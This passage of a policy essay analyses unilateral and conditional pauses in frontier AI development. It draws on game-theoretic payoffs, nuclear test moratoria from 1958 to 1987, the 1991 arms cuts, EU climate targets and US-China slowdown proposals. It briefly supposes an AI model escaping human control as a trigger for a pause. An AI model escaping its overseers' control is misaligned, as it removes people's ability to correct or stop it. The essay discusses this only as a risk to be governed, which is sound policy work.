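Alexander's case may not fully apply to a pause with a restart clause. According to Irving, Alexander admits deep into the essay that he is arguing against a strawman. Alexander's definition also suggests this limit, because a developer that will restart if nobody follows does have a plan for a continuing race. Alexander had earlier complained of a similar misunderstanding by opponents of a pause. In the Astral Codex Ten dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, but the opponent keeps objecting to a pause by the United States alone.

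### Is a conditional promise easier to obtain?

If a company is willing to stop alone, it should also be willing to stop when everyone else does, since it gives up less that way. More companies should therefore accept a conditional pause than an unconditional one, and campaigners would do better to ask for a conditional one. Irving thinks Alexander's essay makes the game theory look simpler than it is.

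A conditional promise also requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and Irving observes that companies tend not to act on such evidence. Anthropic's policy illustrates the difficulty, since it requires strong evidence about every close rival. A company can decide to begin a pause on its own without such evidence.

Under Irving's plan, the company must still eventually judge whether rivals have followed. But the plan changes the result when the evidence is unclear, as the table shows for a six-week pause.

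| What rivals do | Conditional promise | Pause first, with an invitation | SURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, and can prove it | The developer stops too | The pause continues | The developer stays stopped |
| Say they have stopped, but cannot prove it | The developer carries on | It stops for six weeks, then has to judge | The developer stays stopped |
| Carry on | The developer carries on | It stops for six weeks, then restarts | The developer stays stopped |

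Pausing first guarantees a six-week pause, whatever the evidence about rivals. By the end of it, however, the company will be under commercial pressure to restart, and a rival that really has paused may not have had time to prove it. The company could reduce the risk of restarting in that case by deciding before the pause what evidence it will accept.

A conditional promise may well be easier to obtain and still achieve less, because it does not get anyone to stop first.

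### Why the right to restart matters

In the two-developer example, an open-ended lone pause by A invites B to carry on and collect 4. Now suppose that the payoffs build up evenly over a year and that A will restart after six weeks unless B joins. If B carries on, it has six weeks alone at the frontier and then 46 weeks of racing, which gives it

(6 × 4 + 46 × 1)/52 ≈ 1.35.

B gets 3 if it joins a pause that lasts the year. The threat to restart takes away most of what B would gain by ignoring the invitation. If B does ignore the invitation, A's payoff falls only from 1 to about 0.88. The example assumes that six weeks are not enough to decide the race and that B can trust A to stay stopped once B has joined.

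B must also believe that A would restart. It usually will, since A has strong commercial reasons to restart. But if A thinks racing is extremely dangerous, it may prefer to stay stopped even while B continues, as in the version of the example where each side would rather accept a rival's lead than join a race. The more alarming the reasons A gives for its pause, the more B may doubt the threat to restart. Amodei wrote in November, in a passage that Lifland quotes, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A company that stopped for that reason would struggle to convince rivals that it would restart in six weeks.

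### Alexander's answer to his critics

Vitalik objects that Plan C is "basically the exact same thing" as the openly nationalist case for winning the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate now so that they have time to do good later. He also cites Alexander's own earlier advice to prefer "asymmetric" weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for those who are right. Racing gives no such advantage, because any developer that trusts itself can use the same argument.

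In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that these companies might fail to arrange one, but denied that the next step should then be to press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". A country can favour nuclear disarmament without scrapping its weapons while its enemies keep theirs, and someone can hate war without asking Ukrainian soldiers to desert.

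These comparisons work well against SURA and less well against Irving's pause. A country that surrenders or disarms cannot easily reverse the decision, but a developer that stops training for six weeks keeps its models, computers and staff. A closer comparison would be a short ceasefire that ends if the enemy keeps shooting. The risk of such a pause depends on how much progress rivals can make before it ends.

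Pace also objects that the analogies leave out the danger from the careful side's own project. In one of his alternatives, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone. One country secretly builds up enough of them to threaten extinction and seize power, and another does the same to get there first. Pace asks whether a third country that stops the first plot should reward the second or punish it. If each project could cause a catastrophe by accident, the careful side's lead is worth less than Alexander's examples suggest. How much less depends on how far a careful developer can reduce that risk, and Pace and Alexander disagree about that.

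### Six weeks from a three-month lead

Suppose A is 13 weeks ahead of B. A pauses for six weeks and invites B to join. The effect on A's lead depends on which work A stops and how B responds.

| What happens during the six weeks | A's lead at the end |
|---|---|
| A stops all progress and B carries on | 7 weeks |
| A stops all progress, and B slows by a quarter because it learns less from A | 8.5 weeks |
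| A stops all progress and B joins after two weeks | 11 weeks |
| A delays only pretraining, at Lifland's estimated cost of two to three days | More than 12 weeks |

A pause that hardly slows A down preserves A's lead but may give B little reason to respond. If A stops everything, it makes a real sacrifice for B to match, but it loses almost half its lead if B refuses.

The invitation also gives B a reason to delay accepting, since B gains a week on A for every week it waits. A could require late joiners to stay stopped for longer. If B joined two weeks late, for example, A would restart two weeks before B when the joint pause ended and recover its original lead. B would then gain nothing by waiting, but it would have to trust A during those last two weeks.

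Alexander's Plan C would save all 13 weeks for a pause just before the most dangerous stage. To compare the two uses of the lead, suppose that B either joins at once for a year or refuses. If B joins with probability *p*, the early invitation on average gains 52*p* weeks of joint pause and uses up 6(1 − *p*) weeks that A could have used later. The invitation is worth making when *p* exceeds 6/58, or about 10%, even if A's safety work during the six weeks has no value.

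Late weeks may be more valuable, because researchers could then study the systems that pose the danger. If one late week is worth three early ones, the required chance rises to 26%. It also rises if A might bring about the same joint pause with a conditional promise, which A loses nothing by making. If such a promise has a 10% chance of success, stopping first must have at least a 19% chance, or 33% if late weeks count triple. Stopping first would therefore have to make a joint pause about two or three times as likely as a promise would.

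The calculation assumes that A will still have its lead later. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, expects that when Anthropic wants to pause for alignment research, it will have less than a month to do so. If A had a four-week lead and stopped completely for six weeks while B continued, A would end up two weeks behind. But that lead would also limit Plan C's final pause to four weeks. A small lead therefore makes it more dangerous to pause first but less useful to save the lead for later.

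### Whether a costly first move persuades rivals

An insincere company loses nothing by making a conditional promise, so rivals learn little from hearing one. Pausing first seems to be better evidence of sincerity because it sacrifices research time, and Lifland gives this as one reason for the United States to pause before negotiating with China.

However, accepting a loss by pausing first is not enough to prove good faith. In the two-developer example, an honest A gains 2 if B believes it, because both then pause and A gets 3 instead of 1. A dishonest A that persuades B to stop and then secretly resumes gains 3, because it gets 4 instead of 1. If both types would lose the same amount by pausing first, any loss large enough to deter the dishonest developer will also deter the honest one. B can infer something about A's honesty from the pause only if a dishonest A would lose more by pausing.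 This is somewhat plausible, since a developer that intends to cheat probably values its lead more.

Pausing first does more to persuade B by reducing B's risk. While A is paused, B can join without fear that A is pulling ahead, and the two can arrange inspections. B is at risk again if A can restart in secret, so a lasting joint pause still needs verification. A company could make its invitation more convincing by letting outside evaluators confirm its pause before it asks anything of others.

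Sceptics doubt that rivals would believe even the initial pause. In the 2023 debate over *AI pause will likely backfire*, the policy researcher David Manheim wrote that a halt announced by a single company or country is "not credible without assurances". He expected it to do little about the wider race and to favour the least responsible developers. Inspections of the pauser could supply those assurances, but they would not stop irresponsible developers from taking advantage of the pause and carrying on.

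Anthropic's pretraining delay provides little evidence about whether rivals would follow a pause, because the company did not present it as an invitation to do so. A fair test would need a developer to state what it had stopped, what rivals should do in return, and when it would restart.

### Whether the pauser can restart

A pause that whoever started it cannot end would have most of the disadvantages of SURA. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends in the short run on investment, which depends on momentum. Investors scare easily, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of low funding. After that, AI would advance only as computer chips gradually improved.

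Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this kind of fear hard to understand. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. To her, the worry is like a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from stopping too much AI is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little.

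Both are writing about a halt to AI development in general. If only one company pauses for six weeks, its rivals keep the industry's investment going, so an AI winter is unlikely. But the company's own investors may move their money to competitors, and researchers who want to build more capable models may leave. Irving's plan reduces these risks somewhat, because staff can work on alignment or products during the pause and return to their old work afterward, and the continued product work supports revenue. Publishing a restart date would also reassure investors, but it would help rivals too, since they would know how long they need to hold out.

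A company could also restart too readily, because it judges for itself whether others have followed and can always find some rival that has not. To prevent this, it could name the rivals that matter and ask an outside evaluator to decide whether they have paused. That would add some of the complexity that Irving's plan avoids, though the company could settle the terms after pausing.

### What one developer's restraint can achieve

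Carlsmith (2026) examines restraint more broadly in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay published in March. He works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. He starts from the fact that safety work takes time. If developers do not have enough time at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe, the result could be human extinction. AI systems that do alignment research help a great deal, but what they achieve also depends on how much time they have.

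One developer can give itself some of that time. During a six-week pause, its researchers and their AI assistants can study the current models before the company trains stronger ones. The company can also practise stopping. Carlsmith thinks the case is quite strong for "building the brakes", or creating the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. A company that has moved its capability staff to other work and back once will know how to do it again. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is similarly valuable as practice.

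Even an international agreement would struggle to restrain research on better algorithms, which Carlsmith considers much harder to monitor or prevent than access to computing power. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement can produce more capable AI. When one developer pauses alone, every other developer's computing power remains unrestricted. This matters little during a six-week pause but could matter a great deal over two years.

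Carlsmith also warns that restraint can do net harm. His main concerns are that international schemes may concentrate power and that restraint may unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. The first concern hardly applies to a lone company's pause, which creates no new authority, but the second applies if the pause outlasts the lead that democracies hold. He adds that poorly judged restraint can cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Progress can also build up during a pause and then reach society all at once. A company that stopped only its large training runs could cause such a jump by applying six weeks of new research to its next run.

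Carlsmith separates "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. A company that has paused alone can do both itself. If rivals accept its invitation to join, the companies have to agree on when each of them may train a more capable model, and they may have to show one another enough information to justify each decision. Carlsmith expects countries to find this difficult without sharing algorithms and other secrets, which rival companies would also be reluctant to share. A developer can therefore begin Irving's pause without settling these terms, but it will need them as soon as others join.

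## Conditional restraint in nuclear testing, nuclear arms and climate policy

AI developers have had little time to keep or break promises that depend on what their rivals do. Governments made similar offers during the Cold War and in climate talks, and the outcomes are now known. The table describes five of these offers.

| Offer | Trigger | Matching condition | Evidence | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
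| United States halts nuclear tests, 1958 | Talks on a test ban begin | The Soviet Union does not test | Each side's own instruments | A Soviet test, or the end of one year |
| United States forgoes atmospheric tests, 1963 | None; the promise applies at once | No other state tests in the atmosphere | Each side's own instruments | Another state's atmospheric test |
| Soviet Union halts nuclear tests, 1985 | None; the halt begins at once | The United States halts too | Each side's own instruments | A series of expiry dates and, for a time, the next US test |
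| United States withdraws short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | None | None, though Washington hopes Moscow will follow | No inspections or exchange of data | Either side can change its policy |
| European Union cuts emissions by 30% instead of 20%, 2007 | A global climate agreement for the years after 2012 | "Comparable" cuts by other developed countries and adequate efforts by richer developing ones | National pledges and emissions records | None stated |

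### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and public fear of fallout grew (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests on its own. President Eisenhower distrusted the timing, pointing out in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that the Soviet Union had just finished an unusually intense series of tests. The Soviet Union also reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with a series it had announced long before. Readers of Anthropic's November announcement similarly suspected that the company had paused when it had little to lose.

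That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study whether instruments could detect tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

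Eisenhower made the US offer on 22 August, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). If the other nuclear powers agreed in principle to negotiate a ban, the United States would stop testing for a year from the start of talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Under any resulting agreement, it would extend the halt one year at a time if inspections were working and wider arms control was progressing.

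All three powers rushed to carry out tests in the two months before the talks opened on 31 October. AI developers that set a common date for a pause would have the same reason to start large training runs just before that date.

The Soviet Union kept testing after the talks began. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said the tests released the United States from its offer, but he kept the halt in place "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped. An automatic exit would have ended the moratorium in its first days.

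The promises became looser over the next year. The Press' *ATOM TESTS* (1959) quotes a Soviet pledge of 28 August 1959 not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did. The pledge left unclear whether that included France, which exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In December 1959, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the US halt would expire at the end of the month. The United States would then be free to test and promised only to give notice first. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested for another 20 months.

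On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it held the first test on 1 September. The White House (1961) called the Berlin crisis a pretext. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin later argued that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that Moscow could not let it keep this advantage. The side that is behind has more reason to end a halt, because a halt preserves the other side's lead.

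Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961, after three Soviet explosions. US atmospheric tests resumed only on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet one. Much of that delay was political, since Kennedy's advisers disagreed and the British prime minister hesitated to lend Christmas Island as a test site. In Gan's model of an AI pause, delaying a restart by even one or two months made cooperation much harder to sustain.

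The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Laboratories had kept designing weapons throughout the halt, as Eisenhower had said the American ones would, so each side probably had a backlog of designs to test. This is a precedent for Carlsmith's warning that progress can build up during an AI pause and then arrive all at once.

US officials had worried about secret Soviet tests, but the Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, so better detection would not have saved it. The calculations about secret breaches in the two-developer example assume that each side prefers a joint pause to a race, and by August 1961 the Soviet leadership apparently did not.

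### Three inspections a year or twenty

Negotiators spent most of the moratorium arguing over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 inspections a year, or a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later considered eight to ten enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy would have accepted six or even five. The Soviet Union offered two or three and at times refused any.

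These figures imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year. The table assumes that the total includes any secret tests and that inspectors choose at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of inspecting a single secret test | Chance of inspecting at least one of ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 8 | 8% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |

In the two-developer example, the chance of detection had to exceed one in three to deter cheating. By that standard, none of these quotas would deter a country from conducting just one test. Eight inspections would deter a programme of ten tests, but three inspections would not. Real inspectors would do better than this because they would go to the most suspicious sites first. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have settled for an "imperfect" system that discouraged cheating, but conservative senators insisted on an ironclad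 one.

Khrushchev objected to inspections for a different reason, writing in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion of inspections had some basis, since Eisenhower had hoped they would help open up Soviet society. An AI developer that lets inspectors in similarly risks revealing that it is further behind than its rivals think.

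The two sides even disagreed about how many inspections the United States had offered. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The US negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten, in informal talks without an interpreter.

### Kennedy's promise of June 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added, "We will not be the first to resume", according to the State Department's *328. Editorial Note*. The promise needed no inspectors, because countries could detect atmospheric tests from abroad. Kennedy said it was no substitute for a treaty but hoped it would help bring one about, according to a fuller text of the speech from the Council on Foreign Relations.

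The promise required little of the United States at first, because its last atmospheric series had ended in November 1962 and it had no tests under way to cancel. But it did give up something its military wanted, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called in April for energetic testing "in all environments".

Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev immediately ruled out all inspections, so the negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it 80 to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

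It is hard to say how much of this was due to Kennedy's promise. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, and Burr and Montford credit it and secret messages between the leaders with breaking the deadlock. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and both had reasons to put pressure on China's nuclear programme. The United States had also proposed much the same limited treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the promise helped the two sides reach a bargain that was already available.

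The US promise depended on all "other states", so it would not have lasted. France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years, and any such test would have released the United States. The treaty survived those tests. It lets each party judge for itself whether events have endangered its supreme interests and, if so, withdraw with three months' notice.

The treaty's limited scope made agreement possible but also reduced what the treaty achieved. Underground testing became routine, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop new weapons.

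### Osgood's graduated steps

Kennedy's speech resembled a strategy that the American psychologist Charles Osgood had set out in a book the year before. Osgood called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites the rival to respond however it chooses. If the rival responds well, the first side takes a larger step. If the rival takes advantage, the first side answers in proportion and then tries again. It never gives up so much that it cannot defend itself. Unlike a conditional commitment, GRIT does not make the first step depend on the rival.

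The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), sees similar uses for unilateral measures today. Governments can take them quickly, and the measures may restart stalled talks, but they typically lack a joint monitoring system.

### The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. This was a much larger first step than Osgood recommended.

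Gorbachev repeatedly extended the moratorium and changed its terms. In March 1986 he promised not to test until the United States tested again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban*. In April, the day after an explosion in Nevada, the Soviet government said it was no longer bound by this promise, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* reports. It still did not test, and in August Gorbachev extended the moratorium to 1 January 1987. By December the United States had carried out 23 tests during the moratorium, according to a Soviet memo in the Wilson Center (1986) archive. Senior Soviet officials proposed resuming tests after the first US test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). Soviet testing restarted that February.

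The Soviet offer failed because the Reagan administration did not want a mutual moratorium. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that a moratorium was "not in our security interests". The administration preferred that both sides keep testing, so neither the invitation to join the halt nor the Soviet threat to resume testing gave it a reason to stop. The threat was also weak, since US tests continued for months without ending the Soviet halt.

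US analysts at FBIS (1986), a government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev's August speech was mostly addressed to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States, so persuading Reagan may not have been the main aim. According to the Soviet memo, the moratorium had "great importance in political terms" despite the US refusal. An AI company that pauses first could also gain public support even if no rival follows, and it would need to decide beforehand whether that was enough.

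### The announcements of autumn 1991

President George H. W. Bush had more success with unilateral steps six years later. On 27 September 1991, he announced deep cuts in tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea). Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* and Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

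| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| On land | Bring home and destroy all ground-launched short-range weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles; store air-defence warheads and destroy some of them |
| At sea | Remove all from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy some and store the rest | Remove all from surface ships and multipurpose submarines and store them |
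| On aircraft | Cut the stockpile of gravity bombs by about two-thirds | Halve the stockpile, as Russia promised in January 1992 |

Neither leader needed a treaty, because each wanted most of these cuts anyway. The Cold War was ending, and the United States had less use for nuclear weapons abroad. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, both governments also feared that Moscow would lose control of Soviet warheads. Members of a nationalist movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize some in the early 1990s. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and the warheads would have stayed in place in the meantime.

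Sokov and Potter estimate that the two sides cut at least 25,000 tactical weapons, more than any treaty has achieved. But nobody can check the Soviet and Russian share of that figure. The announcements gave proportions of the arsenals without the starting numbers, and estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. In 2004 Russia reported a reduction of 75%. Depending on the starting number, it could have cut 9,000 weapons and kept 3,000, or cut about 16,300 and kept about 5,400.

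The United States and Russia also understood "central storage" differently. The United States meant sites far from the bases where missiles, ships and aircraft were deployed, while Russia meant any store under a particular department of its defence ministry, including some at naval bases. A Russian general said in 2007 that the weapons could go back on ships if necessary. The two countries began exchanging percentages in 1997 but stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999. Late in 2004 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound, though it probably went on to finish the cuts. In 2018 it called the promises fully relevant.

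Gorbachev had proposed turning the announcements into a verifiable treaty, but Washington was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. The lack of a treaty still matters because estimates of Russia's warheads for such weapons differ. In April, the Congressional Research Service (2026) cited a US admiral's figure of "up to 2,000" and an independent estimate of 1,477.

Tactical nuclear weapons also complicated a more recent conditional offer. In September 2025 President Putin said that Russia could keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, after it expired if the United States did the same. Russia had stayed out of parts of the treaty's verification system since 2023, according to a February brief from the Congressional Research Service (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the next day a senior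 US official called Russia's advantage in tactical weapons "intolerable" and criticised New START for leaving them out, as reported in Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

### The European Union's two targets

At a summit on 8 and 9 March 2007 (Council of the European Union, *Presidency Conclusions*, 2007), European leaders said the EU would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever others did. It would cut them by 30% as part of a global agreement if two conditions were met. According to a statement to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2007), other developed countries had to commit to "comparable emission reductions", and the more advanced developing countries had to contribute adequately according to their responsibilities and capabilities.

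The EU's environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, said the unilateral target was meant to set an example and help convince the United States, Agence Europe reported. The 30% target would apply under a worldwide agreement, which Dimas wanted by the end of 2009. Anthropic's two lists of safeguards have the same structure.

The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 did not produce the agreement the EU wanted. Countries listed their own targets under a short political accord, and the EU never judged them sufficient for it to raise its own target to a 30% cut. How the targets compared depended heavily on the starting year. US emissions had risen by about 16% between 1990 and 2005, while EU emissions had fallen, partly because heavy industry collapsed in formerly communist countries.

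| Target for 2020 | Cut from 1990 | Cut from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, unconditional | 20% | About 14% |
| EU, conditional | 30% | About 25% |
| United States, at Copenhagen | About 4% | 17% |

The United States was offering a larger cut than the EU's unconditional target if measured from 2005, but only a fifth as much if measured from 1990. In early 2009 the European Commission had proposed judging comparability by income per head, emissions per unit of output, past cuts and population growth, but other countries had not agreed to that test. Developed countries reported their emissions every year, so the evidence was good, but there was no agreed standard to apply to it. OpenAI's adjustment clause also leaves "comparable" undefined.

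The reward for matching was also small. The extra ten percentage points amounted to about 1% of world emissions, too little to change what the United States or China would do at home. Some other governments had also made their higher targets conditional. Japan offered a 25% cut only if all major economies joined a fair agreement, so some of the promised cuts depended on other countries committing first.

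The EU exceeded its unconditional target. Its emissions were about a quarter below the 1990 level by 2019, before the pandemic cut them further. The condition therefore protected the EU from a burden that was lighter than its governments had feared.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Halting nuclear tests and pausing AI training both stop the visible part of a programme, but research can continue. The nuclear powers kept their arsenals when they halted testing, and an AI developer that pauses training keeps the models it already sells.

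The comparison is weakest on detection. Instruments in other countries can pick up the shock waves from nuclear explosions and the fallout from those above ground. A training run produces neither, and outsiders who can see a data centre cannot see what its computers are doing. In this respect AI is closer to the stored warheads of 1991 than to the atmospheric tests of 1963. Developers could copy the 1963 solution and limit only what others can most easily check, such as the largest training runs, but the work might then move to wherever the limits do not apply, as nuclear testing did after 1963. Lifland's low estimate of what a pretraining delay achieves suggests that this could easily happen.

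The 1991 cuts are a poor guide to whether AI developers would give up something they value, because Bush and Gorbachev were discarding weapons that had become a liability, while AI companies hope to sell more capable models. The cuts are more comparable to inexpensive safeguards, which Anthropic's general upleveling commitment covers.

Outsiders are also a more immediate problem for an AI pause than they were for limits on nuclear testing. The superpowers could tolerate French and Chinese tests because their own arsenals were far larger. Frontier AI developers are much closer in capability, so one that refused to join could overtake the others during a pause shorter than the moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

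Pressure at home takes a different form too. Eisenhower and Kennedy had to overcome opposition from generals, weapons laboratories and senators, but they did not risk losing customers to the Soviet Union. A chief executive who pauses AI development may lose customers and staff to a competitor, and shareholders can sell their shares the same day. However, a government can order every AI developer in its territory to stop, whereas nobody could give such an order to Washington or Moscow. Like the Cold War powers, the United States and China still have to rely on each other to reciprocate.

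## Proposals for a conditional slowdown by the United States and China

If every American developer agreed to slow down but China carried on, the United States would be slowing down alone. A developer's promise to slow down if OpenAI and Google do too therefore soon gains a second condition, that China slows down as well.

The size of the American lead limits how much delay a purely American agreement can achieve. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers keep their full pace. The gap closes after 18 months, with American progress delayed by nine months. If the Americans slow by only a quarter, the gap lasts three years, but the delay is still nine months. Without China's participation, American developers can delay their progress by only about the length of their lead before Chinese developers catch up, whatever pace they choose. The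 delay might be somewhat longer if Chinese progress depends on ideas from the leader, as in Gan's model.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give similar figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, so a longer pause would also depend on other countries.

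Companies cannot meet these conditions on their own. Anthropic can open its own offices to evaluators, but it cannot inspect a data centre in China or make promises for its American competitors. Only governments can do those things, so the offers that company leaders made in 2026 depend partly on what the US and Chinese governments are willing to discuss.

### What the two governments have agreed

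During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements side by side, and the wording is almost identical. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called them an AI dialogue. Both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

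In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Another account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the governments still had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

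A hotline could help the United States and China use an event, such as a model escaping control, as the trigger for a pause under a later agreement. If the government of the country where it happened reported the escape, both sides would know of it at about the same time. But a hotline carries only what a government chooses to report, and it gives neither side evidence that the other has stopped training.

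Trump has been reluctant to go further. At the September summit he did not want to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. This condition depends on the outcome of the race, not on China's conduct, so China could not accept it as an offer. A joint slowdown would satisfy it, because the gap between the two countries would stay much the same. Yet on 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That rules out the kind of arrangement that would best protect the American position while adding guardrails.

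After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Each country can follow this principle without slowing its research.

### Amodei's changing view

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sceptical of a slowdown. In his January essay "The Adolescence of Technology", the subject of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He didn't "see how we could possibly convince them to stop", because the technology has enormous economic and military value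 and nobody could enforce a deal.

In a February interview with the New York Times, Amodei was open to a slowdown by both countries if each could verify that the other was complying. By September he had made global coordination the third step of his plan for pacing AI, though only "to the extent this is possible". In November he described that step as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he applauded the White House for the incident channel.

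Amodei's position has changed less than it first appears. In January he argued that authoritarian states would not want to stop and that nobody could hold them to a promise. A verified slowdown would address the enforcement problem, but Amodei has never said that he expects China to want one. The developments that led him to call for pacing in September made extra time more valuable but did not make a deal easier to reach, and in November he still called a pause infeasible.

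Export controls are still an awkward part of his position. Anthropic has argued, in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. In a joint slowdown, China would be cooperating with the country that restricts its supply of chips. In 1961, the Soviet negotiator Tsarapkin made a similar objection to the nuclear test moratorium, that it preserved the American lead.

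### Three proposals compared

Three groups outside government have worked out what a deal might contain. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The AI Futures Project, which published a widely read forecast of disaster in 2025, proposes that the United States pause first and then negotiate. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

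| Part | Draft superintelligence agreement | AI Futures Project's plan | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; the limits apply once the agreement is in force | None; the United States should pause as soon as possible | AI comes too close to escaping human control |
| Matching condition | The United States and China both join, then bring in other states | None for the first pause; a lasting slowdown needs a deal with China | At least the United States and China sign |
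| Promised act | Ban large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Stop AI research and development, then negotiate a slowdown | Halt unsafe training |
| Evidence | Tracking of AI chips, inspections, intelligence and interviews with researchers | A judgement about China's intentions; any deal would add verification | Audits overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes |
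| Exit | A years-long record of success in alignment, among other conditions | Talks fail and China seems determined to race | Presumably, the institutes judge the risk acceptable again |

### The draft superintelligence agreement

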